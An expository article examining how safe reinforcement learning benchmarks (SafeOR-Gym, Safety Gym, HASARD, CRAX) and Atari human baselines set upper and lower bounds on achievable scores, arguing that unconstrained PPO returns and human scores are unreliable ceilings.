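*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small task in which the smallest upper bound is strictly above the best safe score. The designer knows a transition probability only to within a range, and the policy must meet its constraint for every value in that range. If the range shrinks to a single known probability, this gap disappears. Gaps can also arise when an agent sees only part of its surroundings and has no memory. Such an agent may be unable to mix policies, because it cannot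 remember which one a coin toss selected.

In all these cases g(λ) remains a valid upper bound. What fails is the promise that the smallest one is attainable.

### The right multiplier can still give an unsafe policy

If someone can solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, strong duality reduces computing a bound to finding the best multipliers, which *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as fairly simple. In this respect, constrained learning seems hardly more difficult than the ordinary kind. However, an agent trained at the best multipliers will not necessarily be safe.

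In the delivery game, for example, always taking the fast route has a penalised return of 7.1875 at λ = 3/16, the same as the best safe mixture. An algorithm that maximises penalised return at exactly the right multiplier could therefore learn to always take the fast route and incur four times the permitted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains Altman's results, points out that for a fixed multiplier some deterministic policy always maximises penalised return, but the best safe policy may have to randomise.

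The post's example has two rooms. An agent that starts in the left room can stay and earn nothing, or cross to the right room and earn 1. An agent that starts in the right room also earns 1. A second tally gains 1 when the agent starts in the right room and loses 1 when it crosses, and its average may not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left 60 per cent of the time and only the first step counts, always crossing breaks the constraint, while never crossing satisfies it but earns 0.4 on average. Crossing two times out of three just satisfies the constraint and earns 0.8, so ruling out random choices halves the best safe score.

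There can still be good reasons to rule out randomized policies. The post mentions accountability and explainability, which suffer when chance determines what a customer sees or how a car drives. Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the best safe score and makes it much harder to compute. The linear program no longer applies, and even deciding whether any safe deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

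### Why training does not certify an upper bound

Computing g(λ) requires finding the highest penalised return over all policies, which Paternain and colleagues acknowledge is intractable in general. For a game like Doom, training PPO on reward minus λ times cost gives the penalised return of one policy, which is only a lower bound on g(λ). If training goes badly, that return can fall below the best safe score, so it cannot be relied on as an upper bound on that score.

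Suppose that training at λ = 0.5 in the delivery game gets stuck on the slow route, giving a penalised return of 6.5. That number is not a valid ceiling, because a player who took the middle route every time would exceed it. Likewise, if training gets stuck at λ = 0, where the trained agent is the unconstrained reference, its return may not be a ceiling.

Paternain and colleagues show that restricting policies to a sufficiently flexible neural network loses almost nothing, because some setting of its weights comes close to the best policy. PPO may not find that setting, however.

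Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked how often PPO finds an optimal policy. They took 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks (67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen suite and 33 grid worlds) and shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. A program then listed every reachable state in each task, up to tens of millions, and the result of each action in it. They used this list to compute the exact optimum and compare PPO with it. Within 5 million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks.

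Of the 60 tasks on which PPO fell short, 24 had a simple solution. An agent could have played them perfectly by always choosing the action that would lead to the most reward if it played at random from then on.

These tasks have no cost function and at most 200 steps per episode, and HASARD's agents train a hundred times longer, so the 39 per cent miss rate doesn't carry over to Doom. It does show that PPO can miss an optimum even in small, deterministic versions of familiar games. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is some deterministic task with A actions and T steps on which it needs about T × Aᵀ ÷ 2 steps of play for an even chance of finding the optimum. With three actions and 20 steps, that is about 35 billion. Most real tasks are far easier, but a flattened training curve doesn't prove that a particular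 task is one of them.

A poorly trained safe agent still gives a valid lower bound on the best safe score, though a weak one. But if the reference agent is poorly trained, its score may fall below the best safe score, and then it is not a valid upper bound.

### What a bound applies to

A bound applies to one version of a task, with given actions, observations and budget. Adding a fourth route with a reward of 9 and a cost of 5 to the delivery game raises the best safe score from 7.1875 to 9. The old upper bound is still correct for the game with three routes. Similarly, a player who can see a map of the whole level might reach a score that no policy could reach from a first-person view.

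Some bounds do carry over to a changed task. More actions, more information or a larger budget can't lower the best safe score, so a lower bound still holds after any of these changes, and an upper bound still holds after the reverse changes. The player's score of 7 at a budget of 5 is still a valid lower bound at a budget of 8. The upper bound of 7.1875 still holds at a budget of 4, where the best safe score is 7.

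The best safe score also depends on where the agent starts. In an ordinary decision problem with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, one policy is best from every start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this is no longer true once there is a constraint. In the two-room example, an agent that starts on the left 60 per cent of the time should cross two times out of three, but one that starts there 75 per cent of the time should cross only one time out of three. Changing how often a benchmark uses its easy and hard layouts can therefore change the best safe score, even if the layouts themselves stay the same.

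### SafeOR-Gym's computed optima

*SafeOR-Gym* can compare agents with a computed optimum because most of its tasks are deterministic planning problems with explicit equations. Ramanujam and her co-authors gave these to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver that can find the global optimum even when the problem is not convex. Gurobi narrows an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value until they meet, which proves that its answer is optimal, whereas a training run provides no such proof.

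One task, SchedMaintEnv-v1, is the compressor scheduling problem with random breakdowns. Each compressor fails at its nominal limit, one day earlier or two days earlier, with equal probability. The solver receives the failure dates in advance, so it can run each compressor to its last safe day, while an agent has to service it early or risk a breakdown. The solver does at least as well as any agent in every episode, so its average score is an upper bound.

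Such a bound can be loose. For example, suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one of which is closed at random each morning, and earns 10 for getting through and 0 otherwise. The perfect-information bound is 10, but a driver who has to guess can't average more than 5.

The solver computes these optima with no constraint violation allowed, while an agent counts as feasible with a violation of up to 25. The best safe score at a budget of 25 may therefore be higher than the solver's figure, and an agent that used its allowance well could in principle beat the "optimum". The same applies to the perfect-information bound.

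An algorithm meets the benchmark's test of "reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35 per cent of the optimum and its violation is below 25. At least one algorithm passed in five of the eight main environments, and none passed in the other three. For the five, the table gives the highest reward among algorithms with a violation below 25. For the other three, it gives the algorithm with the lowest violation, with ties going to the higher reward.

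| Environment | Task | Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvMgmtEnv | Ordering stock along a supply chain | CRPO | 7,598.66 | 0 | Passed |
| SchedMaintEnv-v0 | Running and servicing compressors | TRPOLag | −1,272.61 | 19.85 | Passed |
| SchedMaintEnv-v1 | The same with random failures | TRPOLag | −1,217.24 | 21.35 | Passed |
| UCEnv | Switching power generators on and off | TRPOLag | −218,334 | 9.19 | Passed |
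| GridStorageEnv | Running batteries and generators on a grid | SACLag | −68,690.5 | 0.03 | Passed |
| BlendingEnv | Blending streams to a specification | FOCOPS | 0.01 | 180.22 | Failed |
| RTNEnv | Scheduling batches in a chemical plant | TRPOLag | −12.16 | 71 | Failed |
| STNEnv | A variant of the same plant | TRPOLag | −11.34 | 71 | Failed |

Two of three further environments in the appendix passed. The third, a scheduling task for a plant that separates air into liquid gases, failed with violations above 11,000 for every algorithm.

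Results on GridStorageEnv show the risk of inferring the best safe score from agreement among agents. SACLag's operating costs were 24 per cent lower than those of the best of three other agents, TRPOLag, CRPO and CPO, which all finished with rewards between −90,000 and −96,000 and almost no violation. A reader who saw only those three might take −90,000 for the limit. SACLag's result calls for some caution, however, because *SafeOR-Gym* also reports a large difference between its violations in the last round of training and in the evaluation. By the benchmark's definition of a large difference, SACLag's violation in that last round must have been above 100.

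### Is 35 per cent a defensible line?

No algorithm got its violation below 25 in any of the three failures, so they would have failed under any reward threshold. The 35 per cent line matters only for the passes, and more for some than for others.

In UCEnv the optimum is −197,258, the negative of the lowest possible operating cost. TRPOLag's schedule cost 10.7 per cent more than this minimum, and FOCOPS's cost 11.7 per cent more. The environment would pass with a threshold of 15 per cent, even without the allowance of 25, because FOCOPS's schedule had no violations.

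Results on InvMgmtEnv are much closer to the 35 per cent threshold. The optimum is 11,265.97. CRPO scored 7,598.66, which is 32.6 per cent below the optimum, and passes. CPO scored 7,303.2, which is 35.2 per cent below, and fails. A 30 per cent threshold would have moved the whole environment to the list of failures, and *SafeOR-Gym* gives no reason for choosing 35 over 30.

Percentages of reward also depend on where the designer puts zero. Suppose the company in InvMgmtEnv had to pay a fixed rent of 5,000 per episode. The best plan would stay the same and CRPO would still be 3,667 short of it, but its shortfall would rise to 58.5 per cent and it would fail the 35 per cent limit. A fixed subsidy of 10,000 would instead bring the shortfall down to 17.2 per cent. The limit can therefore be stricter in one environment than in another because of income or costs that no decision affects. The violation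 limit of 25 has a similar weakness, because violations in RTNEnv are mostly a count of breaches, whereas those in the compressor tasks include a weighted amount of unmet demand.

An appendix to *SafeOR-Gym* better tests what the line means by running two textbook stock-keeping rules in InvMgmtEnv. The (s,S) rule orders enough to bring stock, including orders on the way, up to a target whenever it falls to a set level. It earned 7,610.42, slightly more than the best trained agent. The (r,Q) rule orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It earned 10,948.9, which is 2.8 per cent below the optimum and 44 per cent more than CRPO.

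It is hard to call a task solved when a one-sentence rule does so much better than every trained agent. The 35 per cent threshold is defensible as a rough filter for tasks on which agents have learned something useful, but it is too generous as a definition of "solved". Reporting the shortfall itself would be more informative than reporting a pass. In InvMgmtEnv, the agents' scores give a lower bound of about 7,600. The (r,Q) rule raises it to about 10,950 if the rule kept to the constraints, but the appendix gives no figure for this. The solver's optimum is 11,266, so even the rule's score could be improved slightly.

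## Unconstrained PPO as a ceiling

Few benchmarks come with a solver that can compute an optimum, so researchers usually compare safe agents with an agent trained on reward alone. If that agent is poorly trained, its return may not be an upper bound on the best safe score. On some tasks, agents within the cost budget have achieved higher returns than the PPO agent used as the ceiling.

### Safety Gym's unit of measurement

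The practice goes back to Safety Gym in 2019. Its tasks pay reward on different scales, so an average of raw returns would mostly reflect the tasks with the largest numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divided each agent's return by that of their own unconstrained PPO agent on the same task:

normalised return = J_r ÷ J_r,ref

Here J_r is the agent's average return per episode at the end of training. J_r,ref is the same measure for PPO, averaged over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise. Every algorithm ran with three seeds on each of the 18 constrained tasks. PPO scores 1 on every task by definition, and the other algorithms averaged as follows.

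| Tasks | PPOLag | TRPOLag | CPO | Unconstrained TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.784 | 1.094 |
| Nine with some hazards | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 1.127 |
| Nine with dense hazards | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 1.061 |
| Six with Point, a simple robot | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 1.436 |
| Six with Car, a wheeled robot | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 1.158 |
| Six with Doggo, a four-legged robot | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 0.688 |

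CPO has the highest return of the three safe methods, but it was far over budget.

PPOLag's score of 0.24 would mean it was 24 per cent of the way to a solution only if the best safe score equalled PPO's return. If the best safe score were 0.3 of PPO's return, PPOLag would have reached 80 per cent of it, and if it were 0.9, only 27 per cent. The results give no reason to prefer one of these figures over the other. The 0.24 is also an average across three robots. PPOLag earned nothing with Doggo and about 0.36 with each of the other two.

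Ray and colleagues used PPO's results, which they called "characteristic metrics", as a common unit and did not present PPO's return as a ceiling. They also warned that they had tuned each algorithm by hand and that the results did not indicate the best each could do.

### When TRPO beat the reference

The last column of the table shows why that warning matters. TRPO also ignored cost, and with the Point robot it averaged 44 per cent more return than PPO. It exceeded the budget by slightly less than PPO did, so the extra return didn't come from incurring more cost. PPO had not found the best way to collect reward. With Doggo, however, TRPO earned only 0.688 of PPO's return.

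The 1.436 is an average of six ratios, so one task could account for much of it. For example, a ratio of 3 on one task and about 1.12 on the other five would give about the same average. But PPO would then have earned only a third of another agent's return on that one task.

CPO's results with Point also count against treating PPO as a ceiling. CPO is designed to limit cost, and its excess over the budget was about a third of PPO's, yet its return averaged 1.005 times PPO's. Dividing by TRPO's return instead of PPO's would lower TRPOLag's score with Point from 0.565 to roughly 0.39, even though the agent and task would be the same.

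Short training may be part of the explanation. Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car agents for 10 million steps, compared with 500 million in HASARD and CRAX.

### HASARD's claim and its own results

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues write that unconstrained PPO ignores cost and sets upper bounds on reward and cost "in all environments". But in the appendix they limit this claim to most tasks on Level 2. Elsewhere in the appendix they suggest only that PPO might be a reasonable upper bound on reward, and then turn to a human player for a better comparison.

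The claim about cost holds in the main results, where PPO has the highest cost on every task and level. The claim about reward holds on all of Level 1 but fails on two tasks at each of the higher levels, or four of 18 cases in all.

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | Highest return | Its cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, Level 2 | 4.24 | 99.59 | 7.59 (PPOCost) | 6.20 | 50 |
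| Armament Burden, Level 3 | 1.99 | 118.22 | 2.78 (PPOPID) | 33.89 | 50 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, Level 2 | 40.09 | 19.63 | 40.37 (PPOCost) | 15.56 | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, Level 3 | 49.36 | 23.72 | 49.95 (PPOCost) | 19.79 | 5 |

The differences in Detonator's Dilemma are about 1 per cent, which could easily be noise, and PPOCost was far over budget there. The two Armament Burden results matter more. On each level, four of the five other methods earned more than PPO, including PPOPID, which earned 5.50 on Level 2. PPOCost earned 7.59 on Level 2, 79 per cent more than PPO's 4.24, at about a sixteenth of PPO's cost. Because PPOCost was well within budget, the best safe score is at least 7.59, allowing for sampling error, and PPO's score can't be an upper bound on it. HASARD's human player also earned more than PPO on several tasks.

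The claim would also fail with a different unconstrained algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues also tested TRPO on Level 1, where it earned less reward than PPO in all six tasks, though the difference in Precipice Plunge was only 0.01. TRPO's cost was higher than PPO's in Armament Burden and Volcanic Venture, so PPO doesn't set an upper bound on cost either when TRPO is included.

### How attention to cost can raise return

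An agent with an extra restriction can earn more than one without it because the restriction can make a good policy easier to find, even though it can't raise the best possible return. This may happen in Armament Burden because of its rules.

Heavier weapons earn more on delivery, but once the load w exceeds the carrying capacity c, the agent slows down from its normal speed v₀:

speed = max(0.1 × v₀, v₀ − v₀ × (w − c) ÷ c)

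An agent carrying one and a half times its capacity moves at half its normal speed, and one carrying double moves at a tenth. (The text beside the formula gives the minimum as 25 per cent, not 10.) Overloading therefore reduces return as well as safety, because a slow agent makes few deliveries.

PPO can learn this only from reward, which arrives late. The agent picks a new action every four frames and trains with a discount factor of 0.99, so a delivery 100 actions away, or about 11 seconds of play, counts for only 37 per cent of its value. The agent also has to learn that a weapon it picked up much earlier delayed the delivery.

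The agent incurs a cost as soon as it picks up a weapon that overloads it. The cost at that step is the excess weight as a fraction of capacity, and the agent then incurs a tenth of that at each step while it stays overloaded. An agent that receives this signal can learn to avoid the heaviest weapons before it learns how they affect deliveries. Level 3 adds acid pits, which take all the agent's health and carry a large cost, so the cost also marks a hazard that ruins the return.

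PPO's cost of 99.59 on Level 2 fits this account. If cost accrues at each of the 2,100 steps, carrying double the capacity for a whole episode gives a total of about 210. PPO's cost therefore equals that of nearly half an episode spent at a tenth of normal speed.

Tomilin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but HASARD's zero-cost version offers some support for it. In that version, an overloaded agent drops all its weapons, which is a harsher but more immediate consequence than it faces under the default rules. PPO still received no cost signal, but it learned from this consequence to leave heavy weapons alone and earned 13.97 on Level 1, compared with 9.68 under the default rules.

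The 13.97 is also a reason to doubt that PPO's 9.68 is a ceiling on Level 1. PPO's average cost in the zero-cost version was 0.70, and each overload adds 10 to the cost, so the agent was overloaded only about once in 14 episodes. The two versions of the game differ only when the agent is overloaded. The same policy should therefore earn about 14 under the default rules, with almost no cost, if the two experiments were otherwise alike.

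### Results that do not match

HASARD's experiments may not all have been run the same way. Tomilin and colleagues gave cost a weight of 1.0 for PPOCost in their main experiments and tried the same weight again when comparing weights on Level 1, but the returns differ. In Armament Burden, PPOCost earned 5.47 in the main results and 0.13 in the comparison. In Detonator's Dilemma, it earned 27.60 in the main results and 18.39 in the comparison.

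With a weight of 0.1, PPOCost earned more than the main PPO agent in all six tasks. It earned 128.61 to PPO's 51.64 in Volcanic Venture, and 609.65 to PPO's 243.42 in Precipice Plunge. These returns may not be comparable; if they were, PPO would have missed more than half of the available reward in both tasks. PPO, TRPO and P3O all finished within a point of 243 on Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, which suggests the cave has a fixed depth. The reward is proportional to the distance descended, so a return of 609.65 would require a descent two and a half times as long.

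The difference could come from a different version of the tasks, a different reward scale or a mistake in the table. The published paper doesn't explain it. Until someone explains it, the comparison of weights isn't evidence for or against PPO as a ceiling.

### Two errors in opposite directions

PPO's return can mislead in two ways. It may lie below the unconstrained optimum because training went badly, and the unconstrained optimum may lie far above the best safe score because safety is expensive. The two errors partly cancel:

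reference − best safe score = price of safety − training shortfall

Neither the best safe score nor PPO's return can exceed the unconstrained optimum. Safety constraints can lower the first, and imperfect training can lower the second. PPO's return is at or above the best safe score only when the shortfall from training is no larger than the reduction from the constraints.

In the delivery game with three routes, the unconstrained optimum is 10 and the best safe score is 7.1875. The table shows how a perfect safe agent would score if PPO settled on each route.

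| Route PPO learns | PPO's return | Normalised return of a perfect safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 7 | 1.03 |
| Slow | 4 | 1.80 |

If PPO learns the fast route, the perfect agent seems to have 28 per cent left to gain. If PPO gets stuck on the middle route, the perfect agent scores close to 1, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. A normalised return near 1 therefore does not show that the reference is good.

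CRAX shows the training shortfall unusually clearly. In several of its tasks, the only listed difference between levels is what incurs cost, such as a speed limit. An agent that ignores cost therefore faces the same problem on all three levels, with the same unconstrained optimum. Yet PPO's average return over ten seeds varied a great deal between levels in two of the four tasks below.

| CRAX task | What changes between levels | PPO, Level 1 | PPO, Level 2 | PPO, Level 3 |
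|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | Speed limit | 5,376 | 5,966 | 2,583 |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit | 5,230 | 3,532 | 3,868 |
| Spider Lift | Feet that must stay off the ground | 16.8 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Reacher Reach | Number of flat hazards | 205.9 | 203.6 | 206.2 |

If nothing else differs between the levels, an agent on Level 3 of Humanoid Velocity could earn at least 5,966 by ignoring the speed limit. PPO's return on that level would then be at least 57 per cent below the unconstrained optimum. Dividing a safe agent's return by PPO's Level 3 return would give a score more than twice as high as dividing it by the Level 2 figure.

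In Point Goal, where a robot visits a series of goals, PPO fell below the best safe score as well. On Level 2, PPO earned a return of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, just within the budget of 25. This level introduces solid obstacles, which block the robot and add to its cost, so attention to cost might have raised the return, as in Armament Burden. But PPOSauté earned 61.3 at a cost of 126.9, so an agent could double PPO's return without being any safer. P3O also beat PPO on Level 3 while staying within budget. Three safe methods did the same on Level 1 of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must watch where it steps.

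Uneven tuning can make the reference score too low. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of four safe methods in CRAX, but their published comparison leaves out unconstrained PPO. On Level 1 of Point Push, PPO earned 64.5 at the default clipping fraction, less than the 81.2 that PPOLag reached safely with a smaller fraction. PPO might also score higher with the smaller fraction, in which case the old reference was too low for a second reason.

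Point Circle shows the opposite error. A robot earns reward by circling a fixed point at a target distance, but that circle runs outside the permitted area. PPO follows it anyway and earns about 127 on every level. Higher levels shrink the permitted area and add hazards, which forces a safe agent into a tighter loop. The highest safe return was 114.5 on Level 1 (0.90 of PPO's return), 88.4 on Level 2 (0.69) and 57.7 on Level 3 (0.45). Some of this fall may come from weaker learning, but some must come from the rules, since they leave a safe robot less room to circle. PPO's return can't separate the two causes because it stays the same across levels.

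### Why CRAX leaves PPO out

When Tomilin and colleagues needed a common scale for CRAX, they decided against PPO. They wanted to measure how early in training a method reaches a good return:

reward efficiency = average return over the whole of training ÷ R*

R* is the highest final return on that task among the methods they compare, excluding unconstrained PPO. They argue that dividing by PPO's return would push the scores of all the safe methods towards zero on tasks where staying safe means giving up a lot of return.

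On Level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, PPO's final return was 5,376, PPOLag's was 2,443 and P3O's was 1,626. Dividing by PPO's return gives PPOLag a score of 0.45 and P3O a score of 0.30, while dividing by PPOLag's return gives them 1 and 0.67. The ratio between the two safe methods is the same either way, so the choice doesn't affect their comparison within one task. But in an average over tasks, dividing by PPO's return roughly halves the influence of Humanoid Velocity, just because PPO earns more by exceeding the speed limit.

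This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it doesn't show how much improvement is possible. Some method always scores at or near the top of the scale, even on a task where every method does badly. Tomilin and colleagues therefore call the result a relative score. Adding a better method would also lower every other method's score. On Level 1 of Point Push, the divisor was FOCOPS's 64.3, which gave PPOLag's default return a score of 0.41. Dividing instead by the 81.2 from the smaller clipping fraction would lower that score to 0.33.

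The definition of R* doesn't require the top method to be safe, either. On Level 1 of Point Circle, P3O had the highest return of the four methods compared, at a cost of 29.0. The scale there therefore still comes from the return of an agent that exceeds the budget, although by far less than PPO does.

The main CRAX results include PPO only as a reference point. CRAX says PPO gives "a rough sense of the return achievable when safety is ignored", which is fairer than calling it an upper bound, as HASARD does.

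### What the unconstrained reference is good for

Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe, i.e. that an agent could not become safe just by getting good at the task. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the budget on every task and level of HASARD, by a factor of two on Level 2 of Armament Burden and almost 18 on Level 3 of Precipice Plunge. In CRAX, it exceeded the budget in 21 of 24 cases.

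To argue that reward and safety conflict, a researcher must show that PPO earns clearly more reward than the safe agents as well as exceeding the cost budget. A high cost alone doesn't show how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. On Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPO's cost was more than nine times the budget, yet PPOCost earned 98 per cent of PPO's return with almost no cost. On Level 2 of Armament Burden, PPO was less safe and less successful than PPOCost.

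A constraint may still be binding even if unconstrained PPO stays within budget. PPO did so on Level 1 of Humanoid Height, and Tomilin and colleagues concluded that the height limit was not binding there. But they also trained SAC, an unconstrained method that learns from stored experience, and it exceeded the budget on the same level. PPO may therefore have stayed within budget because of the particular way of moving that it learned.

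An unconstrained agent can also show whether a task can be learned at all. In Safety Gym, PPO learned to control the Doggo robot, while PPOLag earned no reward with it. Reinforcement learning could therefore handle the robot's body, and the difficulty was in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. Ray and colleagues drew the same conclusion and called for better methods.

CRAX has the opposite case. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three safe methods from small camera images instead of the usual sensor readings. In five of the eight Level 1 tasks, none of the four learned a meaningful policy. Without PPO in the experiment, a reader might have blamed the safety constraint. Because PPO failed too, the safe methods' low returns are no evidence of how difficult the constraint is, though PPO's failure doesn't prove that these tasks are impossible from images. In the other three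 tasks, every method got lower returns from a camera on the robot than from sensor readings, and lower still from a camera outside it.

A trained PPO agent is less dependable as a starting point for training a safe one. Tomilin and colleagues trained with unconstrained PPO for half of the steps on Level 3, then switched to a safe method. This improved the results in Walker Pathway but not in the other three tasks they tried. In Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS finished over budget.

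Designers can also use an unconstrained agent to set a limit. In CRAX's version of the velocity tasks that Ji and colleagues built for Safety-Gymnasium, the speed limit depends on the speed an unconstrained agent reaches with the same body. The limit is that speed on Level 1, three quarters of it on Level 2 and half on Level 3. For the ant robot, the limits are 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second. Safety-Gymnasium's ant task also uses 2.62.

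A poorly trained reference does little harm here. If the unconstrained agent was slow, the limit is stricter than the designer intended, but it is still the same for every agent.

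## How human reference scores are made, and what passing them has meant

Researchers also compare agents with human players. If a player has the same view and controls as the agent and stays within the budget, the player's score is a lower bound on the best safe score. Readers need to know who played, how long they practised and what they were trying to do to judge how weak that bound might be.

Tomilin and colleagues cite the Atari benchmark as the precedent for comparing HASARD's agents with a person. Researchers have compared agents with people on Atari games since 2013, and have rated the same agents as both superhuman and far below human level.

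### Two hours of practice

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets an agent play games from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent called DQN on seven of these games, using only screen images and the score. For comparison, they reported the median score of an expert human who played each game for about two hours. DQN's average score was higher than the expert's median in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but in Q*bert it scored 1,952 to the expert's 18,900.

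In 2015 DeepMind's researchers extended the test to 49 games, with a professional games tester as the human player. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. This time the human score was the average across those episodes. The sound was off, and the tester could not pause, save or reload.

Atari games award points on very different scales, so the researchers converted each agent's score into a human-normalised score:

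human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

An agent that presses buttons at random has a normalised score of 0 per cent, and the tester has 100 per cent. Subtracting the random score matters because it varies widely between games, from −20.7 points in Pong to 12,850 in Atlantis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the scores used in the formula. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27, or 1,327 per cent. Over the 49 games, DQN's median was 93.5 per cent and its mean was 241.1 per cent, because a few games like Breakout pull the mean up.

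A normalised score doesn't show how close an agent is to perfect play. In Pong, DQN's normalised score was only 132 per cent, but its raw score was 18.9 out of a maximum of 21. In Breakout, it reached 1,327 per cent, though the human record of 864 is more than twice its raw score. The formula is also unreliable when the human tester barely beats random play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the tester finished 3.1 points above random, and Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, reached 397 per cent while still losing by an average of 6.3 points.

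### One agent and three human scores

The human score for a game has changed from paper to paper. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contains different human scores from those used for DQN. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde also print this later set, but credit it to DeepMind's 2015 paper. The table compares DQN's 2015 results with all three sets on the original seven games.

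| Game | DQN, 2015 | Expert, 2013 | Tester, 2015 | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 7,456 | 5,775 | 16,927 |
| Breakout | 401 | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| Enduro | 302 | 368 | 310 | 861 |
| Pong | 18.9 | −3 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Q*bert | 10,596 | 18,900 | 13,455 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 28,010 | 20,182 | 42,055 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,690 | 1,652 | 1,669 |

DQN's normalised score in Beam Rider is 120 per cent against the 2015 tester, 91 per cent against the 2013 expert and 39 per cent against the later set. In Space Invaders, DQN beats two of the human scores but gets little more than half of the third. The comparison is rough, since the 2013 scores are medians and the sessions may have differed in length. But DQN's play is the same in every column, so whether it "beat humans" at Beam Rider depends only on the human reference.

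An agent's score also depends on how it is tested. Atari games are deterministic in this software, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves from the usual start. When researchers started DQN from positions in a human expert's games and let it play for up to 30 minutes, its median normalised score was 47.5 per cent, about half the earlier figure.

### Passing the tester on every game

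By 2019 the best agents scored far above the human tester on most games. MuZero beat the human score on 51 of 57 games, and R2D2 on 52. But Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent57* that such agents often failed to learn at all on the remaining games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns its first point. In Skiing, it receives the five-second penalty for missing a gate only at the end of the run.

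Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human score on all 57 Atari games. It trains a family of policies, ranging from very exploratory to purely points-seeking, and learns which to use for each game. Badia and colleagues judged it with a capped score, which counts anything above the human score as 100 per cent, so a huge score in Breakout can't make up for a failure in Skiing. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) notes that MuZero was ahead of Agent57 by the ordinary mean or median.

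The tester's scores were useful here because they set a minimum for every game and drew attention to the games where agents had learned nothing. Badia and colleagues treat the scores as a mark of "reasonable performance" and accept that they may underestimate what people can do.

The tester also had far less practice. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to almost 53 years of continuous play.

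### The record as a reference

Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's score in the formula with the human world record. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game high scores. On the old scale, where the tester's score is 100 per cent, the median record is about 4,400 per cent.

Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had published results with a median of about 200 per cent when the tester was the reference, but 4.2 per cent when the record was. Toromanoff and colleagues then built a stronger version, Rainbow-IQN, and tested it under stricter rules. Its median was 3.1 per cent, and it beat the record in four of the 58 games.

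Most of those four wins came from playing for a long time. Rainbow-IQN could play Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids for 100 hours without losing, so its score kept rising. With a 30-minute limit it beat only one record, and with a five-minute limit it beat none.

Later agents did better. Fan extended the list of records to all 57 games in the usual set and calculated a mean of 125.92 per cent for Agent57, where 100 per cent matches the record. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports that Agent57 beat the record in three of the first ten games alphabetically. Its score in one of them, Assault, was nearly eight times the record, enough to offset many failures in a mean. In Berzerk, it scored 61,508, more than 20 times the human score in the later set but only about 6 per cent of the record.

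Comparing agents with records is unfair to the agents in some ways. A record is the best game that anyone has submitted, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 100 consecutive episodes. To stop the agent relying on memorised moves, they also made the game repeat its previous action a quarter of the time instead of the one it chose, which record holders don't normally have to cope with. A few records are estimates, because the website lists a time or a distance for them instead of a score.

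A record also isn't a valid lower bound on the best safe score, because that score is an average over episodes. Suppose a game pays 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss. Anyone who plays it a few times will probably have a record of 10, but nobody can average more than 5 in the long run. HASARD's episodes start from random arrangements, so a person's best episode could be largely due to an easy layout. A person's average doesn't have this problem, although a small sample can still make it too high or too low.

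Passing the tester's average was a milestone, and passing the record is usually a much harder one. Neither shows that an agent has reached the best possible score, except in games like Pong, where the record is also the maximum.

### The choices behind a human score

Recent benchmarks have used more human players than the early Atari papers did, and these benchmarks measure different things. *ARC-AGI-3* consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *AI GameStore* adapts existing games made for people.

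| Reference | Players | Practice and playing time | Number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari tester, 2015 | One professional | Two hours of practice, then about 20 episodes of up to five minutes | Average score |
| Atari records | The best known players | Unlimited practice, often hours per game | Best score |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | First-time players | First attempt only | Upper-median number of actions |
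| *AI GameStore* | 106 people recruited online | Two minutes per game, ten games each | Median score |

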